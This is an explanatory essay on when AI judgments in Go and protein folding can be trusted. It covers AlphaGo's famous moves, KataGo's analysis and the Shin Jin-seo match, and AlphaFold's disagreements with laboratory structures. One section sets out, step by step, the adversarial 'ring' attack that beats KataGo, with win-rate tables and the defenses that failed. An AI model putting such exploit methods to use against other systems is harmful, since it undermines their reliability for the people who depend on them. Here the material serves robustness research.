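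AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a published KataGo review of the game, reports that KataGo would have made another exchange first (a move and the reply to it) and then played move 37. Some players who have studied the position with modern engines rate the move lower, as very good but not the best. These verdicts can both be right, because if KataGo prefers to make the exchange first, then move 37 was part of the best plan but not its top choice at that moment.

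All this evidence comes from later, stronger engines and is not proof. KataGo also learned mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaGo's successors did, so it may share some of their errors. Still, the engines' evaluations firmly contradict the commentators' view that move 37 was a mistake, and they don't support Hassabis's description of it as "decisive". The move was sound, and AlphaGo probably had other sound moves available.

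### Move 78 and the reply that AlphaGo missed

AlphaGo was winning comfortably halfway through the fourth game, on March 13. Lee, playing White, then played move 78, a wedge (a stone placed between two opposing stones) in the center. Redmond called it "really brilliant" and said it had enabled Lee to win. Gu Li reportedly called it divine, and DeepMind's page about AlphaGo calls it "God's Touch". The page gives the chance of this move being played as 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37.

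AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake, but its win-rate estimate did not reflect this at first. Hassabis wrote on Twitter that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and then "dived on move 87" (NPR, 2016). Lee won when AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

The estimate fell late, as Chinook's had against Marion Tinsley in 1990, probably because the search did not at first reach the consequences of the wedge. The move's low probability may have delayed the drop further, because AlphaGo's search would have spent very little effort on the positions that followed until Lee played it. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a 2016 forum thread, one participant notes that AlphaGo took only its usual minute or so to reply. He doubts that a somewhat longer search would have helped, because the estimate stayed high for several more moves.

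Yet the wedge should not have worked. Participants in the discussion that apetresc started argued that AlphaGo should have attacked Lee's stone at L11 from directly below, at L10, instead of playing diagonally below it, at K10. An early post there said that Kim Myungwan and a fellow professional known as Haylee, on the American broadcast, couldn't make the wedge succeed if Black answered correctly. The correct answer was hard to see, and An Younggil, another professional, said that he had missed L10 while watching. Players have since reported that some programs find a refutation.

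This complicates the usual account, in which Lee saw that AlphaGo's 70% estimate was wrong. If L10 kept Black ahead, an estimate of around 70% was reasonable when AlphaGo had to choose its reply. The clear errors were the reply itself and the high estimate AlphaGo kept after playing it. A single loss also wouldn't refute a 70% estimate.

If White was already losing, no move could worsen the true value of the position, and the sensible choice was the move that gave the opponent the most chances to go wrong. Lee's wedge was an excellent choice in that sense, and AlphaGo failed to answer it correctly, although the commentators who believed the wedge won by force were mistaken.

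In 2018, a player gave the position to Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, using one of its smaller networks. Before White's wedge at move 78, the program rated Black's chances above 80%, and in about five million simulations it never considered the wedge. Once the wedge was played, it chose the same wrong reply as AlphaGo, even after a million simulations. When two copies of the program played on from a few moves later, Black still won, but a single game between copies of a fairly weak network can't show that Black was still ahead. Leela Zero's wrong reply shows why a second program's agreement with AlphaGo's move 79 would have been poor evidence for the move.

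### A second apparent blunder

The fifth game, on March 15, seemed at first to repeat the fourth. AlphaGo, now playing White, lost a group of stones on the left side. Live commentators had found a continuation that would have caused Lee serious trouble, but at move 58 AlphaGo made an exchange that let the group die. Redmond thought AlphaGo's mistake in that fight was similar to the one it had made two days earlier.

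Fan Hui later studied this moment using the program's internal data. That September, DeepMind released commentaries by Fan and two other professionals (Garlock, 2016, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*). The others were Zhou Ruiyang and Gu Li, who had reportedly laughed during game 2. In his commentary on *Game 5*, Fan writes that the win rate barely changed when the group died. The dead stones also made possible an invasion at move 60 that would have failed earlier. AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at 56% at move 26, above 70% by move 68 and 92% at move 144, and it won after 280 moves.

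Fan calls the sacrifice foolish from the point of view of a human looking for the best move, and thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game early. He suggests that Lee became overconfident after winning the stones and then played too cautiously at move 79, perhaps the move Lee regretted most in the match.

AlphaGo's win-rate estimate stayed near 70% after a real mistake in game 4, and it stayed steady in game 5 after a loss of stones that turned out not to matter much. A person watching the estimate could not have told the two cases apart in time. The estimate was most informative when it fell, but by then AlphaGo had already chosen its move.

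### How professional play changed

Move 37 and AlphaGo's other unusual moves quickly influenced professional players. In a statement that Google DeepMind (2017) published a year after the match, Zhou Ruiyang said that players now felt free to try any move. Public programs of similar strength became available in 2017, and professionals began to check their habits against them.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues measured the quality of about 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo to simulate 10,000 game patterns and compared the win rate after the human's move with the win rate after the move KataGo chose. The quality of play improved little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

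The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played. After the programs arrived, players departed from known sequences earlier, and their new moves got better. With the player and the stage of the game held constant, familiar moves gained about 0.60 points on the researchers' quality index, and novel moves gained about 1.11. Novel moves had scored an average of 0.61 points below familiar ones before 2016, but the gap afterwards was only 0.09.

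Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorized the programs' moves. They discarded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, and the remaining moves still improved. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, though almost every game has reached a position never seen before by then. So did moves played right after an opponent departed from the program's line. These results make pure memorization unlikely. However, KataGo scored every move, so if it misjudges some kind of position, players who learned the same misjudgment from such programs will appear to have improved.

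The study also covered only the first 60 moves of each game. *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* (2026) argues that all the improvement is in those moves, because players can copy memorized engine moves in the opening but do not understand them well enough to play as well once they reach unfamiliar positions. The tests by Shin and colleagues suggest that copying doesn't fully explain the improvement in the opening, but they can't show whether the gains last beyond move 60.

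Professionals' play also became more alike. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied standard patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board, in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. Before a strong program became publicly available in February 2017, the four most popular patterns each year accounted for 8–13% of those played. Soon afterwards the top four's share reached 37%. The previously popular patterns almost disappeared, and one professionals had almost never used rose to 18.7%.

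This fits with the rise in novelty, because players abandoned inherited sequences for new ones and many chose the same new ones. The strongest players changed the most. By 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because the programs recommend moves without explaining them, so a player needs great skill to work out why a move is good and how to follow it up.

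Ten years after Lee's defeat, the best professional still needs a head start against the best programs. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the terms of the match. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that Shin received extra time and a two-stone handicap, meaning he began with two stones on the board. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, he had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

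The handicap put Shin an estimated 18.5 points ahead at the start of that game, with a 99% chance of winning. He won by 11.5 points, but he had lost the first game, and before the match most people in the Go world doubted that he would win more than one. The 99% estimate assumes that a program plays both sides from that position, so it overstates the chances of a human who has to protect the lead against KataGo for more than two hundred moves.

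## KataGo on a classic problem and on positions it misjudges

Most later evaluations of AlphaGo's moves come from KataGo, so they are only as reliable as KataGo's judgment. KataGo works much as AlphaGo did, but its neural network also estimates the final score and which player will own each point on the board. KataGo's analysis has cast doubt on conclusions that strong players reached over many years of study. Against an opponent that novices can beat, it has also rated groups of stones as safe until just before it lost them.

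### Igo Hatsuyoron 120

Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, then the strongest recognized player in Japan, compiled the problem collection *Igo Hatsuyoron* in 1713. Its 120th problem shows a partly filled board with Black to play, and the task is to find the result if both sides play perfectly. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. It involves races between huge groups with no margin for error, and some early choices affect play a hundred moves later. Analysts have spent many person-years on it and published books about it. By 2019, their tentative best line gave Black a win by 3 points.

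Earlier Go programs failed almost completely on the problem. In 2019 David Wu, KataGo's main developer, trained the program specifically on it and described the results on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street. The training started from KataGo's strongest network and took a week on 28 graphics processors. KataGo played against itself as usual, but about 70% of the games started from the problem instead of an empty board. A sixth of those games began at the problem's first position, and the rest began at later positions from human solutions or from lines KataGo preferred.

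Wu did not tell KataGo which moves or scores the analysts believed were correct. He also kept adjusting the points that compensate one side, so that each starting position was an even game by KataGo's current estimate. The problem asks for the exact score, and a program that tries only to win would otherwise have had no reason to fight over the last point.

During the week, KataGo's preferred line kept switching between variations that people already knew. It found the "guzumi", one of the strangest moves in the analysts' main line, only in the last few days. This agreement supports the human analysis, but KataGo's result is not fully independent of it, because many of the training games started from positions in human solutions.

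KataGo also departed from the main line in three places. With its new moves, White wins by 2 points, or at least by 1. The margin is uncertain because the problem assumes Japanese scoring, which KataGo did not yet support, and the scoring it used often differs by a point.

The new moves had some human support, from a preliminary analysis by the professional Michael Redmond and from early study by others that seemed to find them sound. But Wu wrote that their correctness was "not entirely clear yet". In a few lines KataGo's estimate differed greatly from the result of playing the line out, and in some it needed tens of thousands of simulations to settle on what seemed to be the right move. The results also all came from a single, informal training run.

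If just one of the new moves works, it overturns the analysts' 3-point win for Black, and people can check that by studying a limited number of replies. KataGo's answer, a 2-point win for White, needs more evidence, because someone would have to show that neither side can improve anywhere. The analysts' result is therefore in serious doubt, while KataGo's remains a good conjecture.

### Rings of stones

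In his post on the problem, Wu listed large-scale fights and certain unusual shapes as known weaknesses of Go programs. Three years later, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) described a way to exploit one such shape almost every time.

A group of stones that the opponent has surrounded can survive if it encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both. Without two eyes, the group usually has to escape or capture some of the surrounding stones. KataGo is normally very good at judging whether a group will survive, but it failed when its own group formed a closed ring around enemy stones.

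The researchers found this by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but it had no access to the network's internal weights. Its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's. An earlier version had won by inducing KataGo, playing without search, to pass too soon and end the game. The researchers blocked that trick and trained again, and the new adversary learned to win in three steps:

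1. It places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround them, so that KataGo's stones join into a ring.
2. It surrounds the ring from outside.
3. It closes in until KataGo can no longer prevent the capture, which is large enough to decide the game.

Against the strongest KataGo network of the time, the adversary had the following results.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
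|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game, and often the estimate collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. A calibrated program that gives itself a 99% chance should lose about one game in a hundred, but KataGo lost nearly all its games against this adversary. Calibration in ordinary games didn't prevent this, because the adversary steered the game toward positions that KataGo judges badly. For the same reason, the win rates in the table don't measure how often KataGo misjudges a group in normal play, where such rings are much rarer.

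Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then used the method without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on KGS, an online Go server. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. In one win, the program's ring was beyond saving by move 189, but the program did not resign until move 237.

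Other Go programs make the same error. Pelrine beat Leela Zero in the same way, and other people have used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, so a second program's evaluation would have been a poor check here too.

### Why more search helped only partly

As in Leela's chess endings, the network's wrong values mislead the search until it goes deep enough to correct them. Here the search must reach positions in which the adversary has already captured the ring, which gets harder with each additional move between the mistake and the capture.

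Pelrine picked ten positions from games KataGo lost, each the last point at which it could still have won. With 1,600 simulations, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. With 50,000 it found a winning move in five, and with 500,000 in eight.

Those positions came from an early adversary that had trained only against weak searches, of up to 256 simulations. The final version had trained against searches of up to 131,072 simulations and set deeper traps. KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 for the early version. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that the final adversary had won against KataGo at a million simulations, and gave KataGo a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but an adversary can learn to set deeper traps by training against more search.

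### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations. The researchers then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 simulations.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses and trained a new adversary against each. The first was KataGo's own approach, training on hand-made ring positions. A new adversary still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 simulations. Another, which did not use rings, won 91% against a slightly older network at 512 simulations by inducing KataGo to give up two stones for nothing.

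In the second defense, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations, with only about a quarter of the training computation used for the version of KataGo it attacked. The third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that the convolutional network might have learned a local rule for judging groups that failed on large ones. But the transformer still lost 78% of its games to an adversary using rings.

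Tseng and colleagues argue that this result makes self-play training the likelier cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never explore a strategy that would expose its mistake. Human players, by contrast, hardly notice the differences between the rings and find them all about equally easy to defend against.

In August 2026 Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told the game designer Frank Lantz that the well-known ring method no longer works against KataGo, but that KataGo probably misjudges many other patterns that people would find harder to recognize. The failure of familiar attacks is weak evidence that the ring problem is gone, because defended networks in the 2024 experiments also resisted the attacks they had trained on and then lost to new ones.

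### Exact endgames and a small board

Near its end, a Go game sometimes splits into separate small contests, and an exact solver can then work out the best move. The solver identifies the stones that are already safe, calculates the value of each remaining area and combines the results. In *Analysing KATAGO*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to grade KataGo's moves in puzzles from a mathematical book on Go endgames, and in easier positions they derived from those puzzles. White can win each of the original puzzles by half a point.

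| Positions | Network alone correct | Correct with 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 22 original puzzles | 58% | 74% |
| The same 22, with the areas clearly separated | 62% | 77% |
| 126 positions from perfect play of some puzzles | 94% | 98% |
| 371 positions from reduced versions of one puzzle | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The puzzles are deliberately hard, so the low scores overstate KataGo's error rate in ordinary endgames. More troublingly, its success rate rose and then declined as the search limit increased from 100 to 102,400 simulations. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 simulations but switched to a losing one when it searched longer. Its estimated win rates for several losing moves stayed high throughout, so it had never distinguished the good moves from the bad.

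KataGo had particular trouble with long corridors of similar value, where it often chose a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move. A person who knows the mathematical theory can calculate the order of such moves exactly, and would be right to override KataGo however large its search.

On a 7-by-7 board, which is small enough for much deeper analysis, the consensus for decades was that Black wins by 9 points under Japanese rules. In 2020, with KataGo's help, players found a cut for White at move 12 that seems to reduce the margin to 8, according to KataGo Opening Books' *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries*. A program had already played the key moves in 2011, but its developers did not conclude that the margin was smaller.

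The opening book is a large tree of positions analyzed by KataGo, and an algorithm keeps extending it. KataGo's live analysis misjudges a position in one important line, but the book's algorithm corrected the error by exploring further. This probably worked because games on a 7x7 board end quickly, so the analysis reached positions that KataGo judges correctly. KataGo Opening Books does not call the 8-point result proven, since KataGo may have missed something.

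### The match against Shin Jin-seo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the best human player, beat KataGo on terms that favored him. He had a two-stone handicap and far more time to think than KataGo, which could not compute during his turns. Morse adds that KataGo's handicap mode, which makes it play more aggressively when it starts behind, was apparently off. Morse estimates that FineArt, a strong Chinese program, beats professionals about 90% of the time in casual games with the same handicap.

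In the first game, KataGo's opening move was so unusual that Shin concluded the program would try to exploit him instead of playing the best moves. He played too defensively, then too aggressively, and lost. Like Kasparov in 1997, he had inferred his opponent's general strategy from one odd move.

For the second game, Shin chose a long, standard opening sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up, according to the Chinese news article *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). KataGo attacked in the middle of the game, and Shin said he thought at one point that he was losing, but he found the right reply and won by 4.5 points. In the third game he concentrated on territory and avoided fighting, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026). He lost only 7 points of his head start, and Morse thinks Shin gave up some of them deliberately to keep the game simple.

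### Judgment, calculation and when to override

Wu has observed that programs lead humans most in overall judgment, when there are many plausible moves with small trade-offs, and least in long, sharp calculations. He says professionals still occasionally out-calculate the best programs, but nobody beats them by better judgment. In January 2019, after losing to the Korean program HanDol, Shin also said there was "a big difference in judgment" (Aju News). Morse thinks Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games of the 2026 match, but that KataGo was far better at choosing between the positions those calculations led to. However, Shin had much more thinking time, which gave him an advantage in calculation specifically.

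Even where a program's advantage over professionals is smaller, its choice is still more likely to be right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program picks the better of two moves 95% of the time in quiet positions and 85% of the time in sharp ones, while a professional does so 80% of the time in both. If their errors are independent, the program is right in 83% of their disagreements in quiet positions and 59% in sharp ones. Knowing that a position is sharp therefore isn't enough to justify overriding the program. Shin's strategy reflects this, because he mostly tried to avoid the kind of fight in which programs have the smallest advantage. A player who is ahead has little to gain from complicated fights, and humans make mistakes in them too.

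Experts have much better grounds for overriding a program when they can follow a line of play to a definite end, such as the capture of a ring or an exact count of the remaining points. Pelrine could see that the ring was doomed, so he did not have to trust his general judgment over KataGo's. In a quiet position, experts can't check their disagreement this way and have only their general judgment, which is weaker than the program's.

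The moves that Shin disputes fall between these extremes. Morse says that Shin, in commentaries on his championship games, sometimes identifies KataGo's recommendation as an error and gives a different move. Letting KataGo search longer only partly tests his judgment, because the longer search relies on the same network. Playing out Shin's line is more informative, since it shows whether KataGo's evaluation eventually agrees with his, as Chinook's did with Tinsley's.

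## AlphaFold predictions that disagreed with laboratory structures

AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. When its prediction disagrees with a laboratory's structure, either one may be wrong. Biologists determine a protein's shape (some proteins have several) by interpreting measurements, and they sometimes misinterpret them.

### How laboratories find a protein's structure

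A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues. The twenty common amino acids share the same backbone atoms and differ in their side chains. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. A protein structure lists the positions of the protein's atoms in ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter). Neighboring residues along the chain are about 3.8 ångströms apart.

In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, shine X-rays through it and use the scattered beams to calculate a map of electron density. They then fit the protein chain into the map. The map's resolution is also given in ångströms, and a smaller number means more detail. At 1.5 ångströms most side chains are easy to recognize, but beyond 3 many blur. Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) produces a similar map from images of frozen molecules.

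Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy works on proteins in solution. One common experiment gives a peak, rather than a map, when two hydrogen atoms lie within about 5 ångströms of each other. The peak's position gives the frequencies of the two atoms, but many hydrogens have nearly the same frequency, so one peak may fit several pairs. Analysts decide which marks in a noisy spectrum are real peaks and which atoms each peak comes from. A program then searches for shapes that satisfy the resulting distances, and the laboratory usually publishes 10 or 20 that fit about equally well.

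AlphaFold2 uses no measurements of the protein whose structure it predicts. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of laboratory structures. If a laboratory misreads a spectrum, the mistake therefore doesn't affect the prediction unless the laboratory's structure was in the training data. For each new protein, AlphaFold2 compares the sequence of residues with related sequences, mostly from other species. When two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often requires a compensating mutation in the other, so residues that changed together over evolution are probably close together. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, Carlos Outeiral (2026) calls the use of this evolutionary history AlphaFold2's fundamental breakthrough.

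### How CASP scores a prediction, and what pLDDT reports

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a contest that began in 1994. Participants predict structures that laboratories have not yet made public, so nobody can adjust a prediction to fit the answer. The main score, GDT, is:

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

*P*₁ is the percentage of residues whose central carbon atom lies within 1 ångström of its position in the laboratory structure, after software has superimposed the predicted and laboratory structures as closely as possible. *P*₂, *P*₄ and *P*₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If 60% of the residues are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 98% within 8, the score is their average, 82. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review by DeepMind staff, treats a score above 90 as near-experimental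 quality. The formula counts differences from the laboratory structure as errors in the prediction.

AlphaFold also estimates its own accuracy. LDDT is a score that compares the distances between nearby atoms in a prediction with the same distances in a reference structure, so the two structures don't need to be superimposed. For each residue, AlphaFold estimates the LDDT score its prediction would get. This estimate, called pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100. Scores of 90 or more count as very high confidence, 70 to 90 as high, 50 to 70 as low and anything below 50 as very low. *Fold or flop* (2026) stresses that pLDDT reflects only local accuracy. Each half of a protein can score 95 and be correct while the angle between the halves is wrong. No laboratory structure exists for most of the more than 260 million predictions in EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, so users depend heavily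 on AlphaFold's own confidence scores.

At the fourteenth CASP, in 2020, AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4, and only 5 of its 93 predictions scored below 70. Three of the five were for parts of larger complexes, which it was not designed to handle. The other two were for proteins whose structures had been determined by NMR. In *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR*, Fowler and Williamson (2022) considered whether the NMR structures were poor or whether AlphaFold2 had learned from crystal structures and did badly on proteins in solution. Each explanation fit one of the two proteins better.

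### Target T1029: the laboratory structure was wrong

Target T1029 is a 125-residue protein that a cyanobacterium needs to regulate biofilms, which are communities of microbes. AlphaFold2's five models scored 46 or 47 against the laboratory structure, and their backbones differed from it by about 7 ångströms. No other group's model scored above 50. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) investigated the disagreement in *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*.

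The laboratory structure satisfied the distances that the analysts had derived from the spectra, and the Protein Data Bank's standard validation report raised no serious problem. Huang and colleagues compared the structure with the laboratory's original list of peaks, using a score that is 0 for a shapeless chain and 1 for the best fit the data allow. Accurate models generally score above 0.6. The laboratory's models scored between 0.19 and 0.27, and more than half of the predictions in the contest scored higher. The main problem was that the laboratory structure placed many hydrogen atoms close together, but the list had no corresponding peaks for them.

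The list was incomplete. The original analysts had concentrated on peaks that they could assign with little ambiguity, and had left out many others that were present in the spectra. Ning Zhang and Andy LiWang, who had prepared the original samples, worked on a new analysis with two of the assessors:

1. They picked the peaks again. Automatic picking produced far too many, so they removed oddly shaped peaks that neither the laboratory structure nor AlphaFold2's model could explain.
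2. They used a program to work out which atoms each peak came from, and gave it AlphaFold2's five models as a starting point. They also dropped the restraints on backbone angles at five residues in surface loops, because AlphaFold2's models strongly violated them.
3. They used the peaks that the resulting models could not explain to edit the list further, and repeated the process.
4. They calculated the final structure from the resulting distances and other data, starting from a stretched-out chain.

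AlphaFold2's models scored 89 or 90 against the revised structure. This agreement alone is weak evidence, because the models influenced the first three steps. The last step began from a stretched-out chain, so it did not use the models' coordinates, but the models had still affected which peaks the analysts kept and how the program assigned them. However, the procedure does not automatically reproduce its starting model. When Huang and colleagues tried it on MipA, a barrel-shaped membrane protein, it failed to produce the complete barrel because the data lacked the necessary peaks.

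Better evidence comes from testing AlphaFold2's models against measurements not used to make them. Residual dipolar couplings, for example, depend on the directions of chemical bonds relative to a common axis. Another check, ANSURR, compares how rigid each part of a structure should be with how rigid it appears from the frequencies of the backbone atoms. It gives two percentile scores, one for the size of the differences and one for whether the rigid and flexible parts are in the right places.

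| | Original laboratory structure | AlphaFold2 | Revised laboratory structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit to bond directions (lower is better) | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| Rigidity: size of differences (higher is better) | 48 | 88 | 68 |
| Rigidity: pattern along the chain (higher is better) | 30 | 55 | 54 |

The bond directions are the strongest evidence for AlphaFold2's models. The models fitted these measurements better than the original structure did, even though the original analysts had used the measurements to calculate that structure. The revised structure's good fit is weaker evidence, because the analysts used the same measurements to calculate it too. The comparison covers only one of the three kinds of bond that the laboratory measured, because the other two involve hydrogen atoms, which AlphaFold2's models left out.

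The rigidity scores also favor the predictions, but they are less specific evidence because NMR structures in general tend to be too floppy. Fowler and Williamson, who developed ANSURR, analyzed T1029 separately and found that 51% of the contest's predictions scored better than the laboratory's best original model.

AlphaFold2's prediction of the overall fold therefore proved correct, though the revision used no new measurements of the protein. The revised structure fits the peaks slightly better than AlphaFold2's models do, so the prediction was probably not exact.

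### Target T1027: the prediction fitted worse

The other low score was for T1027, a light-producing enzyme of 168 residues from a marine animal. AlphaFold2 scored 66 or 67 on the parts of the protein that had a well-defined position in both structures. In the laboratory structure, a helix near the start of the chain sits in a pocket in the protein's core. In AlphaFold2's models, a helix from the end of the chain occupies that pocket, which can't hold both helices at once.

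This time the laboratory's models fit the peak list better, scoring between 0.64 and 0.68, while AlphaFold2's best model scored 0.58. The backbone frequencies also did not support AlphaFold2's helix. A few peaks, however, fit AlphaFold2's arrangement but not the laboratory's. The protein moves a great deal in solution, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a small fraction of the molecules may take the predicted shape at any moment. AlphaFold2's placement of all five disulfide bonds (links between pairs of sulfur-containing residues) also agreed well with the laboratory structure.

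The test showed that AlphaFold2's prediction for T1027 was wrong about the protein's main shape. This makes the conclusion about T1029 more credible, because the same test can also count against AlphaFold2.

Fowler and Williamson compared AlphaFold2's predictions with NMR structures for 904 human proteins, using ANSURR's combined accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 200. The AlphaFold2 prediction scored at least 50 points higher for 273 proteins (30%), and the NMR structure did for 22 (2%). AlphaFold2 scored higher in 93% of the cases with a gap that large.

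These figures somewhat exaggerate AlphaFold2's advantage, because they use the average score of each laboratory's published models. When AlphaFold2 is compared with the best model in each set, its average lead falls from 28 points to 2. Many of its poor predictions also had low confidence scores. In two examples that Fowler and Williamson examined, the average confidence scores (pLDDT) were 66 and 58.

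A different group obtained similar results on a smaller scale. Tejero, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures*, compared AlphaFold's models of six small, fairly rigid proteins with the experimental data and found that the models fitted the data about as well as the specialists' structures did, or better. DeepMind had used no NMR structures in training, but crystal structures of the same six proteins existed, and AlphaFold may have learned from them. Kovalevskiy and colleagues cite a test on nine small proteins absent from the training set. The predictions fitted the NMR data almost as well as the laboratory structures did, and sometimes better.

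### Register errors in the Protein Data Bank

Structures built from crystallography and cryo-EM data can contain a subtler mistake called a register error. The builder traces the path of the chain correctly but assigns residues to the wrong places along it, so that residue 50 sits where residue 51 belongs, 51 where 52 belongs, and so on for a stretch. This happens easily in blurry maps, especially where there are no bulky side chains to serve as landmarks. Standard checks often miss it because the backbone is in the right place. Anyone who uses the structure to decide which residue to mutate, or which one a drug touches, will pick the wrong residue.

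Sánchez Rodríguez, Simpkin and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep-learning predictions reveals a large number of register errors*, used AlphaFold2 to search for register errors in 16,662 entries with resolutions between 3 and 5 ångströms. For each protein, they compared the contacts AlphaFold2 predicted between residues with those in the published structure. They flagged a possible error if shifting the sequence by one or more places made more contacts match over at least five consecutive residues. They discarded cases where AlphaFold2's average pLDDT was below 65, where it predicted few contacts, or where its model had a very different shape from the published one.

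"Using deep-learning predictions reveals a large number of register errors in PDB depositions" (2024) compared AlphaFold 2 predictions with Protein Data Bank structures determined at resolutions of 3 to 5 ångströms. It reported possible register errors, in which amino acids are assigned to the wrong positions along the protein chain, in 2,954 entries, or 17%. Most were small, and together they affected only 2.3% of the residues. Two-thirds involved a shift of a single position. About 10% of the entries at 3 ångströms contained a possible error, compared with about 20% of those between 3.7 and 5 ångströms, where the resolution is poorer.

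To test these findings, the researchers looked for sharper crystal structures, with a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better, of exactly the same proteins. They found these for 403 of the 4,606 distinct errors, and in 350 of those cases (87%) the sharper structure did not contain the error.

This test may be partly circular. Many of the sharper structures were probably in AlphaFold2's training data, so it may have learned the right answers instead of predicting them. If so, the sharper structures would still contradict the flagged entries, but 87% would be a poor guide to the other 4,203 errors, for which AlphaFold2 had no such structure to learn from. Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues reply that the evolutionary evidence should fit only the correct register. Limiting the test to sharp structures published after the training data ended would show more clearly how well AlphaFold2 predicts structures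 it wasn't trained on.

In another check, the researchers replaced each suspect stretch with AlphaFold2's version, refined the result and measured how well it fitted the flagged entry's own experimental map. The fit improved in 80% of cases, for both cryo-EM and crystallography. This check covers far more of the errors than the 403 with sharper structures, and AlphaFold2 could not have improved the fit by memorizing a structure unless that structure was right.

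A separate program, checkMySequence, which looks for register errors using only the maps, gave less support. It flagged only 90 of the 1,556 errors it could have detected, but it works less well on blurry maps, where most of the errors occur. It also flagged several hundred errors that were not on AlphaFold2's final list. In about 70% of the entries concerned, the AlphaFold2 search had found the same error before the filters removed it.

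The exceptions show why the search can only suggest errors. Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues examined the three sharpest structures that appeared to contain the same error as their blurry counterparts:

- For a protein that ticks use to stop blood clotting, two crystal structures and two NMR structures all agreed against AlphaFold2, which was probably wrong.
- For a bacterial adhesion protein, both registers were real. Which one appeared depended on how the molecules packed together in the crystal.
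- For a bacterial flavoprotein, AlphaFold2 was apparently right and the sharp structure wrong. The same laboratory published structures with AlphaFold2's register six years later.

The search also flagged the human protein calcineurin, one end of which can fold in two ways. The map clearly supported the published version, and the attempted correction made the fit worse.

### How often high-confidence predictions are wrong

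The register search considered only disagreements in which AlphaFold2 was fairly confident and the overall shape was not in dispute. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues tested predictions more broadly in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023). They started from 215 crystal structures published between December 2021 and May 2022, after AlphaFold2's training data ended, and used the 102 with the best maps for most of their tests.

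Researchers compared AlphaFold predictions and laboratory models with electron density maps from crystallography experiments. The correlation between model and map averaged 0.86 for the laboratory models and 0.56 for the predictions, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers calculated the maps without using the laboratory models, so the maps couldn't favor those models. They did use AlphaFold predictions to make the maps, but any resulting bias should have helped AlphaFold.

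The researchers also measured how far each residue's central carbon atom was from its position in the laboratory model.

| AlphaFold's confidence (pLDDT) | Median error (ångströms) | Share with an error over 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
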